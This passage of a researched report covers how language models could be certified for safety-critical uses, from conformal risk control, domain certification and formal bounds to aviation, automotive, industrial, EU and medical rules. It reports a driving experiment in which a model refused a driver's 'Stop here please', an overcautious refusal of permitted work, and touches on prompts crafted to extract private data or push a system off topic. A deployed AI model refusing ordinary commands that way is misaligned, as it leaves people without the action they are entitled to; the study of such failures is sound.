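A fitter who receives an answer cares about the failure rate on accepted cases, which is the share of answers that are wrong. Here it is 8%. If the model answered only one log in five, the same 5% limit would allow a quarter of its answers to be wrong. Raising the threshold can also increase this share, as it does between 0.7 and 0.8, because most of the answers withheld there were correct. The rule can't control the share directly, since it requires a loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

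A target of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration cases, because 1/(n + 1) cannot exceed 1/10,000 even if the model makes no mistakes. That is about a third of the 30,000 logs that the zero-failure bound requires, but the guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected loss is averaged over both the calibration sets the refinery might have drawn and the next case.

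An image experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrates the difference. They used 1,000 images to calibrate a system to miss, on average, at most 10% of the area of growths in the gut. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data into calibration and test images, the system missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the divisions exceeded the target, although some of the variation between divisions came from the choice of test images.

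What a guarantee covers also depends on whether loss is measured per step or per task. *CORA* (2026) applies the method to an agent that operates a phone and limits the expected rate of harmful steps. With a limit of 1% per step, a 20-step task could still have up to a 20% chance of including a harmful step.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) reports that when language models could decline to answer using its method, an average of 75.0% of the answers they gave were correct across six datasets. This was the best result in its comparison, but a quarter of the answers were still wrong. This figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of questions the models answered, and *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that methods should be compared at the same answer rate.

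*KGHaluBench* (2026) measures how often models decline factual questions on their own, without any conformal guarantee. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference answer on 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined about 31% and gave false answers to 30%, while Gemma declined fewer than 3% and gave false answers to 59%. Llama was therefore right on 56% of the questions it answered, and Gemma on 40%. GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49%. If a model declined a similar share of a refinery's logs, an engineer would still need to read about half of them.

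### Keeping answers on topic

Another guarantee limits the answers a system can give, however a user words the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) call this domain certification in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*. For a forbidden answer y, they aim to show that the system's probability of giving y is at most a small number ε for every possible prompt.

Their method, VALID, combines a general model with a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The general model proposes an answer, and the guide calculates the probability of that text without seeing the prompt. The system returns the answer only if

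log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ k·N

where L(y | x) is the general model's probability of answer y to prompt x, G(y) is the guide's probability, N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is an adjustable limit. If the answer fails this check, the general model tries again, up to T times in all. After that, the system declines.

In each attempt, the chance of returning y is at most L(y | x), and the system can return it only if L(y | x) is no more than 2^(kN)·G(y). Over T attempts, the system's total probability M(y | x) of returning y therefore satisfies

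M(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so an attacker can't raise the bound by rewording the prompt. Suppose a user tries to get ten tokens of tax advice from a medical assistant, and the guide gives each token a probability of one in 1,000. With k = 3 and one attempt, the bound is (8/1,000)¹⁰, or about 10⁻²¹.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the general model and a 184-million-parameter guide. To keep the bound below one in 100,000 for every off-topic answer in their test set, the system had to reject 15% of the on-topic answers. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. When the bound had to stay below one in 10 billion, the score fell to 47.7%.

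The bound applies to each forbidden answer separately. With 100,000 forbidden answers, each limited to a probability of one in 100,000, the system could still give one of them every time. Emde and colleagues can't add up the probabilities of all off-topic answers because there are too many to list, so they check the limit on a finite sample. A limit of about one in a billion on each answer is therefore not enough for their example service, which handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year.

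An on-topic answer can also be wrong. The guide evaluates an answer without the prompt, so it might accept "once a year", a sensible reply about tax returns, as advice on how often to shower. In the refinery, "yes" is on topic for every log, so domain certification could stop the log reader from writing isolation procedures but can't stop it from clearing a pipe that is still under pressure, which could be fatal.

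### What formal proofs can cover

A conventional proof about a neural network f has the form

for every input x in a set S, f(x) has property P

For example, an engineer might prove that replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list never changes a classifier's answer to a particular sentence. According to *Lumos*, most earlier work on neural networks proved roughly this kind of property. The paper describes such methods as incompatible with current language models because they do not scale, they calculate a range of possible outputs too wide to be useful, and they need parameters that commercial suppliers keep private.

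Narrower proofs are possible for models with a few billion parameters. For a single prompt, a tool called Beaver calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that the model's answer will satisfy a rule, taking into account every answer the model could generate. It works only for rules where later text can't undo a violation, such as a ban on revealing an email address.

*Lumos* combined Beaver with random sampling of prompts designed to extract private addresses, using 50 prompts for each of ten specifications. The bounds on the probability of keeping an address private averaged 39% to 90% for Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and 52% to 76% for Qwen3 (4 billion). When *Lumos* instead sampled one answer per prompt with the default settings, the bounds were 94% to 99% for both models. Beaver covers everything the model might generate, but the sampled answers reflect only the default way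 of choosing tokens. An operator who changes that setting can therefore void the higher bounds without changing the model.

For a general instruction-tuned model, the desired theorem would be

for every instruction i and input x, Correct(i, x, f(i, x))

Nobody can prove this without a formal definition of Correct. An engineer can write one for the log reader, whose rule about valves and pressure readings is easy to formalise. To write one for every instruction, the engineer would have to specify formally how to interpret any request in ordinary language and determine the right answer, which is the problem the model is supposed to solve. If engineers used a second model as the definition, they would prove only that the two models give the same answers.

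Engineers can still prove properties of the software around a model. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tidies a user's notes and may delete drafts more than 30 days old. The agent can act only through file operations with formally stated conditions, and a small, checked program permits or blocks each operation. In the example, the program blocks two of nine deletions.

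This approach works even if the agent receives an instruction that nobody foresaw, because the conditions apply to its actions, not its understanding of the instruction. A refinery could require a zero reading from the pressure sensor before the software releases a lock. The proof would not cover a faulty sensor or a dangerous action that no condition mentions.

### When the inputs change

The right-turn results in *Lumos* show that a certificate may be a poor guide to performance after a distribution shift. Qwen2-VL has a certified pass rate of at least 78% in clear weather and at most 10% in heavy rain. The clear-weather certificate is still correct, but it doesn't cover driving in heavy rain.

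Conformal risk control has the same weakness, because it assumes exchangeability. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) warns against quoting certified bounds without this assumption. The model must also stay fixed, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) notes.

If the refinery knows how the mix of cases has changed, it can give more weight to calibration cases that are now more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues define the weight of an input x as

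w(x) = probability of x in use / probability of x in calibration

and require, for the new input x,

[Σᵢ w(xᵢ)·Lᵢ(λ) + w(x)·B] / [Σᵢ w(xᵢ) + w(x)] ≤ α

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i. Suppose night-shift logs were 10% of the 500 calibration cases but are now half of all logs. Each night log then has a weight of 5 and each day log a weight of about 0.56. For a new night log and a target of 5%, the weighted losses may add up to at most 20.25. If all the model's mistakes were on night logs, this would allow only four of them, compared with 24 before.

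This repair handles only covariate shift, in which the correct answer to a given log stays the same. Weighting also can't help with a kind of log that never appeared in calibration, because its probability there is zero and the weight would be infinite. The cautious response is to decline every log of that kind, so the method can't justify using the model on a new kind of log.

Another approach is to calculate how much a shift could weaken the guarantee. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If all calibration cases come from one distribution and new cases come from another at distance d, the expected loss is at most α + B·d. With a 5% target and a distance of 0.2, the limit rises to 25%. Nobody can measure the distance to cases that have not occurred.

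*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas et al., 2024) lets developers weight calibration data by its relevance to the new case, which is useful when conditions drift over time. A refinery could give recent logs more weight than old ones, but someone must still judge which past cases are relevant to an unfamiliar one. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies limits on how many attacks a filter misses, but concludes that certification can't replace monitoring for shifts and adaptive attacks.

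Domain certification is less exposed to shift, since its bound holds for every prompt. The bound would also still hold if the developer changed the general model, because L does not appear on the right-hand side, though the developer would have to measure the rejection rate again. Domain certification avoids the problem of shift by guaranteeing less about the content of the answers.

### Certifying an application and its process

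None of these methods includes an authority that decides whether the evidence is good enough. *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process that includes one. A certification authority names a property, such as security or robustness, and specifies the evidence needed to support it. An accredited laboratory collects this evidence, and the authority signs a certificate if it finds the evidence sufficient. The certificate includes the specification and the evidence, so others can inspect them.

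The evidence covers how the developer pretrained the model and adapted it to the task, how the model responds to prompts, and what its output does in the finished application. Since a language model may respond differently each time, the authority lists several acceptable behaviours instead of one expected answer. For a self-driving car that encounters a pedestrian, these could include braking and swerving.

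Bena and colleagues tried the scheme on three parts of a tool that checks the security of cloud systems. The first part recommends checks from a list. When the team shuffled the list, an average of 52% of the recommendations changed with Gemma 3 and 76% with DeepSeek-R1, though the order should have made no difference. An authority would set a limit on this figure and refuse a certificate if the figure exceeded it. The second part, which explains results to non-experts, failed because its vocabulary was too difficult.

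The third part writes configuration files, which had to include three security settings. The team generated ten files for each version of the prompt and counted the test as a pass if at least one was secure. With one version, CodeLlama passed although only one of its ten files was secure. All ten of Qwen3-Coder's files were secure with every version. Requiring one success in ten makes sense if someone checks the files and picks the best, but would be dangerous in a refinery that acts on every answer.

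If a supplier keeps its training process secret, the laboratory must either leave that process out of its assessment or rely on the available documentation. The authority also has to write the list of acceptable behaviours by hand. Bena and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme's practical use is still limited. Safety-critical use would need stricter pass rules, which the authority could set within the same process. For example, it could require a statistical certificate that limits wrong clearances on a stated population of logs, and withdraw approval when the model or that population changes.

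## What do aviation, automotive and industrial rules require?

Bena and colleagues leave it to an authority to decide what counts as a pass. Authorities and standards bodies in aviation, road vehicles and heavy industry settled most such questions long ago for software whose functions engineers had written down in advance. They are now drafting additional rules for components that learn from data, but these rules still require the function and operating conditions to be stated.

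### How conventional aircraft software gets approved

DO-178C is the guidance that the US and European aviation authorities accept for software on civil aircraft. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (Umer, 2025) describes DO-178C as emphasising traceability, verification and risk-based assurance. Engineers first work out what could happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst outcome determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developer must meet and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

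| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Required coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Statements, decisions, and each condition's effect on its decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major, such as possible injuries or a much heavier crew workload | 62 | Statements |
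| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Suppose the refinery's log rule were ordinary aircraft code. A high-level requirement would allow the answer "yes" only if the log records a closed valve and a zero pressure reading. Engineers would refine this into low-level requirements precise enough to code directly. They must be able to trace every requirement to code and at least one test, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Testers derive tests from the requirements and include abnormal inputs, such as a log with no pressure reading.

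They then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. One log with both conditions met and one with neither would produce both outcomes of the decision, which is enough for Level B. Level A also requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself:

| Valve closed | Pressure zero | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

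If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the code would pass the two Level B tests but fail two of these three. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible combinations. If no requirement-based test reaches a piece of code, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code is unnecessary.

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours applies to an aircraft's functions. DO-178C does not assign the software a failure rate, and authorities instead accept evidence that it was developed in a disciplined way. Butler and Finelli's calculations show why authorities don't ask developers to demonstrate a failure rate that low by testing.

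### Which steps fail for a new instruction

If an operator asks the language model to check a handwritten permit, this process fails at the first step, because nobody has written a requirement for that task.

Tracing also fails for the original log question. That requirement exists, but no engineer derived the model's billions of parameters from it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies writing aviation's standard for machine learning, explains that people cannot directly understand a learned model's design or trace it directly to functional needs.

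A language model's program performs much the same sequence of matrix operations for every prompt, so a handful of prompts would exercise almost every statement. Statement coverage gives the assessor very little information because it doesn't measure the parameters, which determine the behaviour that matters.

Engineers can still use conventional checks to verify that the program multiplies matrices correctly, that the installed parameters are the approved ones, and that the surrounding software handles a missing answer. But SAE International's 2021 gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, starts from the premise that existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, likewise told regulators in September that engineers may find it difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements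 down from system to component.

Every neural network lacks traceability, even one that only recognises runways. Aviation's new drafts compensate for this with evidence about data and performance, but that evidence still has to be measured against a requirement, so it doesn't help with an instruction that no requirement covers.

### Aviation's rules for learned components

The joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft in 2026. SAE International and its European partner, EUROCAE, had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists a target of 31 December 2026. The 2025 draft covered aircraft and air traffic systems.

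Its first issue covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on inputs with known correct outputs, and the training must be complete before the model enters service. Developers cannot use the standard if the safety assessment puts the component above Level C, which rules out any function whose failure could by itself kill someone on board.

Language models fit this scope poorly. Instruction tuning is supervised, but pretraining on raw text is not supervised in the usual sense. Developers often then use reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue. A supplier could argue that the first issue covers a small model tuned for one classification task, but this would be harder to argue for a general assistant.

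Freezing the parameters also constrains a language model less than it constrains a runway detector, because a user can give the frozen language model a different job by typing one sentence. To keep its behaviour within tested limits, engineers would also have to fix the instruction and restrict what users can add to it.

EASA is working on binding rules as well as guidance. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA intends these to support AI in the aviation domains that the EU's AI Act identifies, and later in others. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with generative AI to follow. NPA 2025-07 was still a proposal when EASA summarised its work in September 2026.

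The agency sets out its technical thinking in a separate, non-binding concept paper. Issue 02, which EASA published in March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or cooperates with them. It assumes a model frozen at the time of approval, and asks applicants for quantifiable bounds on generalisation. Such a bound can take the form

P(|failure rate in use − failure rate in tests| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

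where ε is the largest acceptable gap and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. The bound applies within an operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions under which the system is meant to work. A runway detector's domain might specify visibility, distance and types of runway. A language model's would also have to specify the permitted instructions, and "any instruction in English" is too vague for anyone to sample from.

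In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge) and operations that need no person present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, reports that it also covers large language models, but would allow off-the-shelf models only after careful evaluation and under strict limits on how critical their function may be. The post describes the operational design domain as a stand-in for traceability, because the developer can't trace an output to a rule but can show that it arose under conditions the system was declared able to handle.

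If that account is right, Europe's guidance has begun to accommodate language models in less critical functions, but applicants would still have to work out how to produce the evidence. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for defining the operational design domain, but no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting them.

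The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes learned AI, which doesn't change once in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. It favours introducing AI step by step, starting with less critical uses. The roadmap is a work plan and doesn't set a test of generalisation or provide a separate approval route for language models.

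Aviation developers have first pursued functions much narrower than instruction following. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility and flight-path prediction as examples. In the undated report *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun to be among the first applications.

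### Road vehicles and the unknown scenario

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to the situation, and how easily someone can control the outcome. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest. As in aviation, the level sets how rigorously engineers must develop and test the software.

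The current edition, from 2018, has no special provisions for language models or other learned components, and no test of generalisation. A manufacturer may change an approved system, but must analyse the effect of each change and repeat the affected verification. If a supplier retrained its model every month, the manufacturer would have to do this every month.

A model can also give a dangerous answer when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers this case under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It applies when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, or when someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. The standard divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The table gives invented examples for a car that takes spoken commands.

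| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The driver asks to park in an empty car park, and the car does so | The driver says "stop", and tests show that the car responds too late |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has tested commands in Welsh, but the car would obey them correctly | Nobody has tested two people speaking at once, and the car would follow the wrong one |

Engineers reduce the known unsafe scenarios by changing the design or limiting where the system may operate. They look for unknown unsafe scenarios through methods such as driving long distances, varying simulated conditions and studying incidents in the field. They must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they don't have to prove that no unknown unsafe scenarios remain, which would be impossible. A manufacturer can use the zero-failure bound to turn an acceptable accident rate into a testing distance.

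In these terms, a model that generalises better makes more of the unknown scenarios safe, but engineers can't tell which ones without testing them, which makes them known. A high score on held-out tasks might therefore mean that the car is safer without giving an assessor much evidence for any particular scenario. ISO 21448 requires engineers to keep looking for unknown scenarios.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. Manufacturers must manage their training and test data, and argue from evidence that the model's remaining errors are acceptable in the vehicle. The specification covers AI in general and leaves gaps when applied to language models. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) find in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*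 that the specification has only a few short sections on value alignment, which it defines as behaviour that matches human values and people's intent for the system.

Feakins, Habli and two colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, point out that a car maker controls the data, training and tests when it builds its own pedestrian detector, but usually controls none of these when it buys access to a general model. It must still show that the model is safe in its vehicle. One of ISO/PAS 8800's suggestions for value alignment is to specify the desired values. With a closed model, a car maker can often do this only by writing instructions into the prompt, a method the researchers regard as untested in safety-critical use.

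### Industrial plant

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and would be the natural starting point for the refinery. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that operates more than once a year, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the limit is ten times lower at each higher level.

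The refinery's limit is one wrong "yes" in 10,000 logs. At ten logs a day, this is

(10 / 24) × (1 / 10,000) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour

which is about four times too high for SIL 1. If the refinery relied on the log reader alone, it would have to tolerate no more than one wrong "yes" in about 42,000 logs. By the zero-failure bound, that means testing the model on 125,000 logs without a wrong "yes", or 1.25 million for SIL 2. Even then, the failure rate would not be enough for approval, because IEC 61508 also specifies how engineers should develop the software, with techniques that become stricter at each level. It was written for conventional programs and sets no test of how well a learned model generalises. In the 2010 edition, the list of techniques for software design includes AI only for correcting faults, and advises against it at SIL 2 and above. As with cars, a change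 to the system requires an analysis of its effects before anyone puts it into service.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses how AI might fit with functional safety standards. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review the first class under existing standards. Those standards are not enough for the second class, but additional methods can fill the gap. No known set of methods can do so for the third. The report also distinguishes AI that makes decisions inside a safety system from AI that engineers use only during development.

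The report does not assign language models to a class by name. A model that answers only the log question might reach the second class, if the refinery could show by testing and monitoring that its errors were rare enough. A model that accepts any instruction fits the third class much better, since no agreed method covers the cases nobody listed.

TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, that would turn this guidance into requirements. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed the specification as a draft in June 2026. TS 22440's rules on language models, frozen parameters and generalisation are therefore not yet settled.

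### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is law, whereas most of these standards bind a manufacturer only through a contract, a regulator's rules or a court's view of good practice. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, and AI for uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in the supply of gas, water or electricity.

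The Act does not exclude language models. The provider of a high-risk system must keep it appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and unexpected situations, for instance through backup plans. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it.

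Providers may sell a system that keeps learning in service, but they must control the risk that its biased outputs feed back into its training. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned the change and included it in the original assessment.

The Act sets no numerical failure rate and no general test of performance on unforeseen tasks. Providers must state a system's intended purpose and test the system against metrics and thresholds suited to that purpose. For a general assistant, this creates the same difficulty as DO-178C's requirements. If a company changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk, the company becomes its provider, with the duties that brings. A plant that bought an office assistant and began using it to clear pipes for maintenance could therefore acquire these duties, if that use counts as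 high-risk, though the plant would probably have no access to the training data.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For aircraft and cars, the Act instead leaves lawmakers to bring its requirements into the existing rules for those sectors. Article 108 provides for this in aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response.

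### When the model drafts and others verify

Engineers can use a language model in a safety project without approving it as part of the product. If the model only drafts the code for the log rule, the team reviews that code, traces it to requirements, tests it and measures coverage, as it would for human-written code. The evidence for safety comes from these checks, so nobody needs to know how well the model generalises. If it performs badly on an unfamiliar request, the team rejects more drafts.

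If the team skips a check because it trusts the tool, DO-178C requires tool qualification, which is evidence that the tool is dependable enough for that use. The level of qualification depends on what the tool could do wrong. For Level A software, a tool whose unchecked output becomes part of the product needs the strictest qualification. A tool that can only fail to detect an error usually needs the lightest. ISO 26262 uses a similar test, based on whether a tool could introduce or miss an error and how likely someone is to catch it.

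Qualification is a poor way to make a general model trustworthy, because the tool needs its own stated requirements and tests, and nobody can write them for every request. Under EASA's approach, an AI tool may not need qualification if people or other systems verify its output fully and independently. Otherwise, it needs qualification in proportion to the risk. According to ELISA, the draft of TS 22440 includes an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

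A small experiment shows why the checks remain necessary. Umer asked five chatbots for code that uses checksums to detect errors in transmitted data, and told each that it had to comply fully with MISRA C++, a set of programming rules for critical systems. A static analysis tool, which inspects code without running it, found 13 to 67 violations in each program. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but failed to compile.

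Twelve of the 18 violations in ChatGPT's code came from a single line of test data. Only one was in the checksum algorithms, and ChatGPT corrected it when Umer pointed it out. He used free chatbots from early 2025 and gave each a single prompt, so the counts are poor evidence about current models. A conventional tool found violations that the chatbots had not avoided, and it would work just as well on code from a newer model.

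Omissions, such as a hazard missing from a model's list, are harder to catch than faulty code. In the SAE conference paper *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) therefore classify engineering uses of language models by how observable the output is, as well as by the model's autonomy and the impact of its work. They conclude that language models can bring substantial benefits as engineering tools but are a significant source of development risk without appropriate safeguards. They also examine how engineers' attitudes can lead them to rely too much on these tools or reject them without justification.

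Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, rate risk using only autonomy and impact. They put documentation support in the lowest risk category, because errors there don't affect the system. Drafting requirements or test cases is a medium risk and needs explicit validation with a person involved. The highest category includes models that work with high autonomy on control logic or verification results. The scheme is a quick way to sort proposals, but its categories are based on judgement rather than failure data.

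Observability is a useful addition to that scheme. If the refinery's engineers ask a model to write both the requirements and the tests for a new interlock, both may contain the same misunderstanding, and the tests will pass. Separate human authors can also share a misunderstanding, but taking both from a single model removes some of the independence that verification relies on. It is safer for people to establish the hazards and requirements from other sources, and then use the model's list to look for anything they missed.

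### Language models in the driving seat

Feakins and colleagues studied the opposite arrangement, in which a language model's answer moves the car. They ran Talk2Drive, an open-source system that converts speech to text, has a language model choose a command script, and executes that script. For each of four models, they spoke 30 commands into a laptop, 10 each for motorway, junction and parking scenarios. The table gives each model's time from speech to action and how often it chose the same script as a simple keyword program.

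| Model | Average time (seconds) | Longest time (seconds) | Agreement with keyword program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 4.6 | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 (language model only) | 105.1 | 63% |

At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 86 metres in GPT-5.2's average response time and nearly 3 kilometres in Gemini's longest. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models which reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for automotive control. Their measurements support this for the set-up they tested, but a smaller model running inside the car could respond much faster. Even then, a low average response time would not be enough, because a control system needs a guaranteed maximum.

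Agreement with the keyword program does not measure correctness. For example, the program and all four models responded to "Please speed up" by choosing a lane change to the left. The models are also hard to compare with each other, because someone spoke the commands again for each model and the speech software transcribed them differently.

Individual failures are more informative. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this refusal left the car without a command to stop. In Claude's run, the speech software returned no text for an instruction to slow down and move right, yet the system chose a lane change to the left. Declining to act would have been better in the second case and dangerous in the first, so a car maker can't fix both by making the model more or less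 willing to act.

Thirty commands are too few to show how common such failures are, and Feakins and colleagues present their results only as evidence that the failures occur. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that didn't stop when told to, was also several years old. But the set-up was easy in one important respect, because the model only had to choose from a fixed set of scripts. A driver who could ask for anything would present many more untested cases.

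Neither this appraisal nor EASA's September 2026 overview mentions an authority approving a language model for a safety-critical control function, though there may be approvals that these two documents don't cover. EASA's overview lists large language models among the emerging technologies to be discussed at a conference that month. The lack of a reported approval is less informative for cars than for aircraft, because car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal standards. A manufacturer there could put a language model into a control system without prior approval from any authority.

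## What does medicine show about approving a general model for a specific use?

A few authorised medical products contain a language model, or their makers claim that they do. In each case, the authority approved the product for a stated purpose, and the manufacturer restricted the general model inside it to that purpose. Studies with patients and clinicians have also tested whether people do better with a model's help, which benchmarks don't measure.

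### Intended use

A medical regulator approves a device for its intended use, the purpose the manufacturer declares, including who will use the device and on which patients. An instruction-tuned model will attempt almost any request, so someone has to restrict it to its intended use.

A hospital might use one model both to write up consultations and to talk to patients with diabetes. Suppose a patient reports a blood glucose reading of 115 mg/dL and the model records 150. In the write-up, the doctor may notice the error before signing. In the diabetes app, the number is used to calculate a dose. If the treatment plan raises the insulin dose when the average of three readings exceeds 130, a patient with true readings of 125, 128 and 115 should stay on the same dose, because the average is 123. The error raises the average to 134, so the patient takes more insulin than they should under the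 plan, which can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The model's error rate is the same in both uses, but an assessor would need much stronger evidence to approve the second.

The use can also determine whether software counts as a medical device. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) reports that in Europe, software that only drafts notes for a doctor to check has sometimes fallen outside the rules, though authorities seem to be moving towards including it. Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* explains that the company's product is in class IIa, the second of four European risk classes, because it suggests diagnosis and treatment codes that later clinicians may base treatment on. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* reports that in January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration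 (FDA) updated its guidance on which decision-support software is exempt.

Approval of a product does not extend to the model inside it. The FDA has discussed letting developers of general models file technical information that device makers could refer to. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

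### An insulin assistant

The clearest American example is UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. In June 2026 the company announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing language models (McGuireWoods, *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, 2026). The FDA's public documents describe a "Conversation Service" but never mention a language model. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that the announcement might refer to a newer clearance than the one on public record, so UpDoc's claim to be first remains unconfirmed.

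The clearance on record (FDA, 2025) covers a narrow purpose, adjusting a patient's insulin dose. A healthcare provider chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, talking or connecting a glucose meter. Software then calculates the next dose from the provider's settings. Each adjustment can change the dose by at most 20% unless the provider specifies otherwise.

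UpDoc also has a rule for symptoms that the treatment plan does not cover. If a patient reports one, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This is a sensible way to handle an unforeseen case because the software does not have to interpret the symptom, but it does have to detect that the patient has reported one. The app might not lock if a patient says "I'm a bit shaky, but it's probably the heat" and the conversational part records that as small talk.

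UpDoc obtained clearance through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The older device, d-Nav, also calculates insulin doses, but patients enter their data on a keypad. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists software documentation, cybersecurity work and studies in which representative patients and providers carried out the critical tasks. The company did no clinical testing for the application. A Stanford team had earlier run a randomised trial of a voice assistant for insulin, and Innolitics describes that trial as the product's clinical origin. The trial finished in December 2022, more than a year before the company publicly described its use of language models, so it is weak evidence about those models.

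Conventional checks work for the dose calculation because the same inputs always give the same dose. The company could trace requirements to software functions, much as an aircraft developer does. Innolitics therefore infers that the main risk from the language model is extracting the wrong facts from a conversation, as in the glucose example. The FDA's public summaries give no error rate for that step. They also don't report how many people took part in the usability studies or how many mistakes those people made.

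### A search assistant for doctors

Europe's best-documented case is Prof. Valmed, which helps healthcare professionals find information for diagnosis and treatment. It obtained the CE mark required for sale in the European Union as a class IIb medical device, one class above Tandem's product. Class IIb devices must have their evidence reviewed by a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess devices. VDE (2025), which worked with the company, describes Prof. Valmed as the first AI decision-support tool certified in this class.

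Hardian Health's *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device* describes the clearance process, which took 18 months. The product uses GPT-4 to search and summarise a closed collection of 2.5 million medical documents. The company classified GPT-4 as "software of unknown provenance", meaning software whose development the manufacturer cannot fully document, and then built its controls around the model. Restricting the sources makes the model less likely to invent a treatment, but it can still misread a guideline or apply it to the wrong patient.

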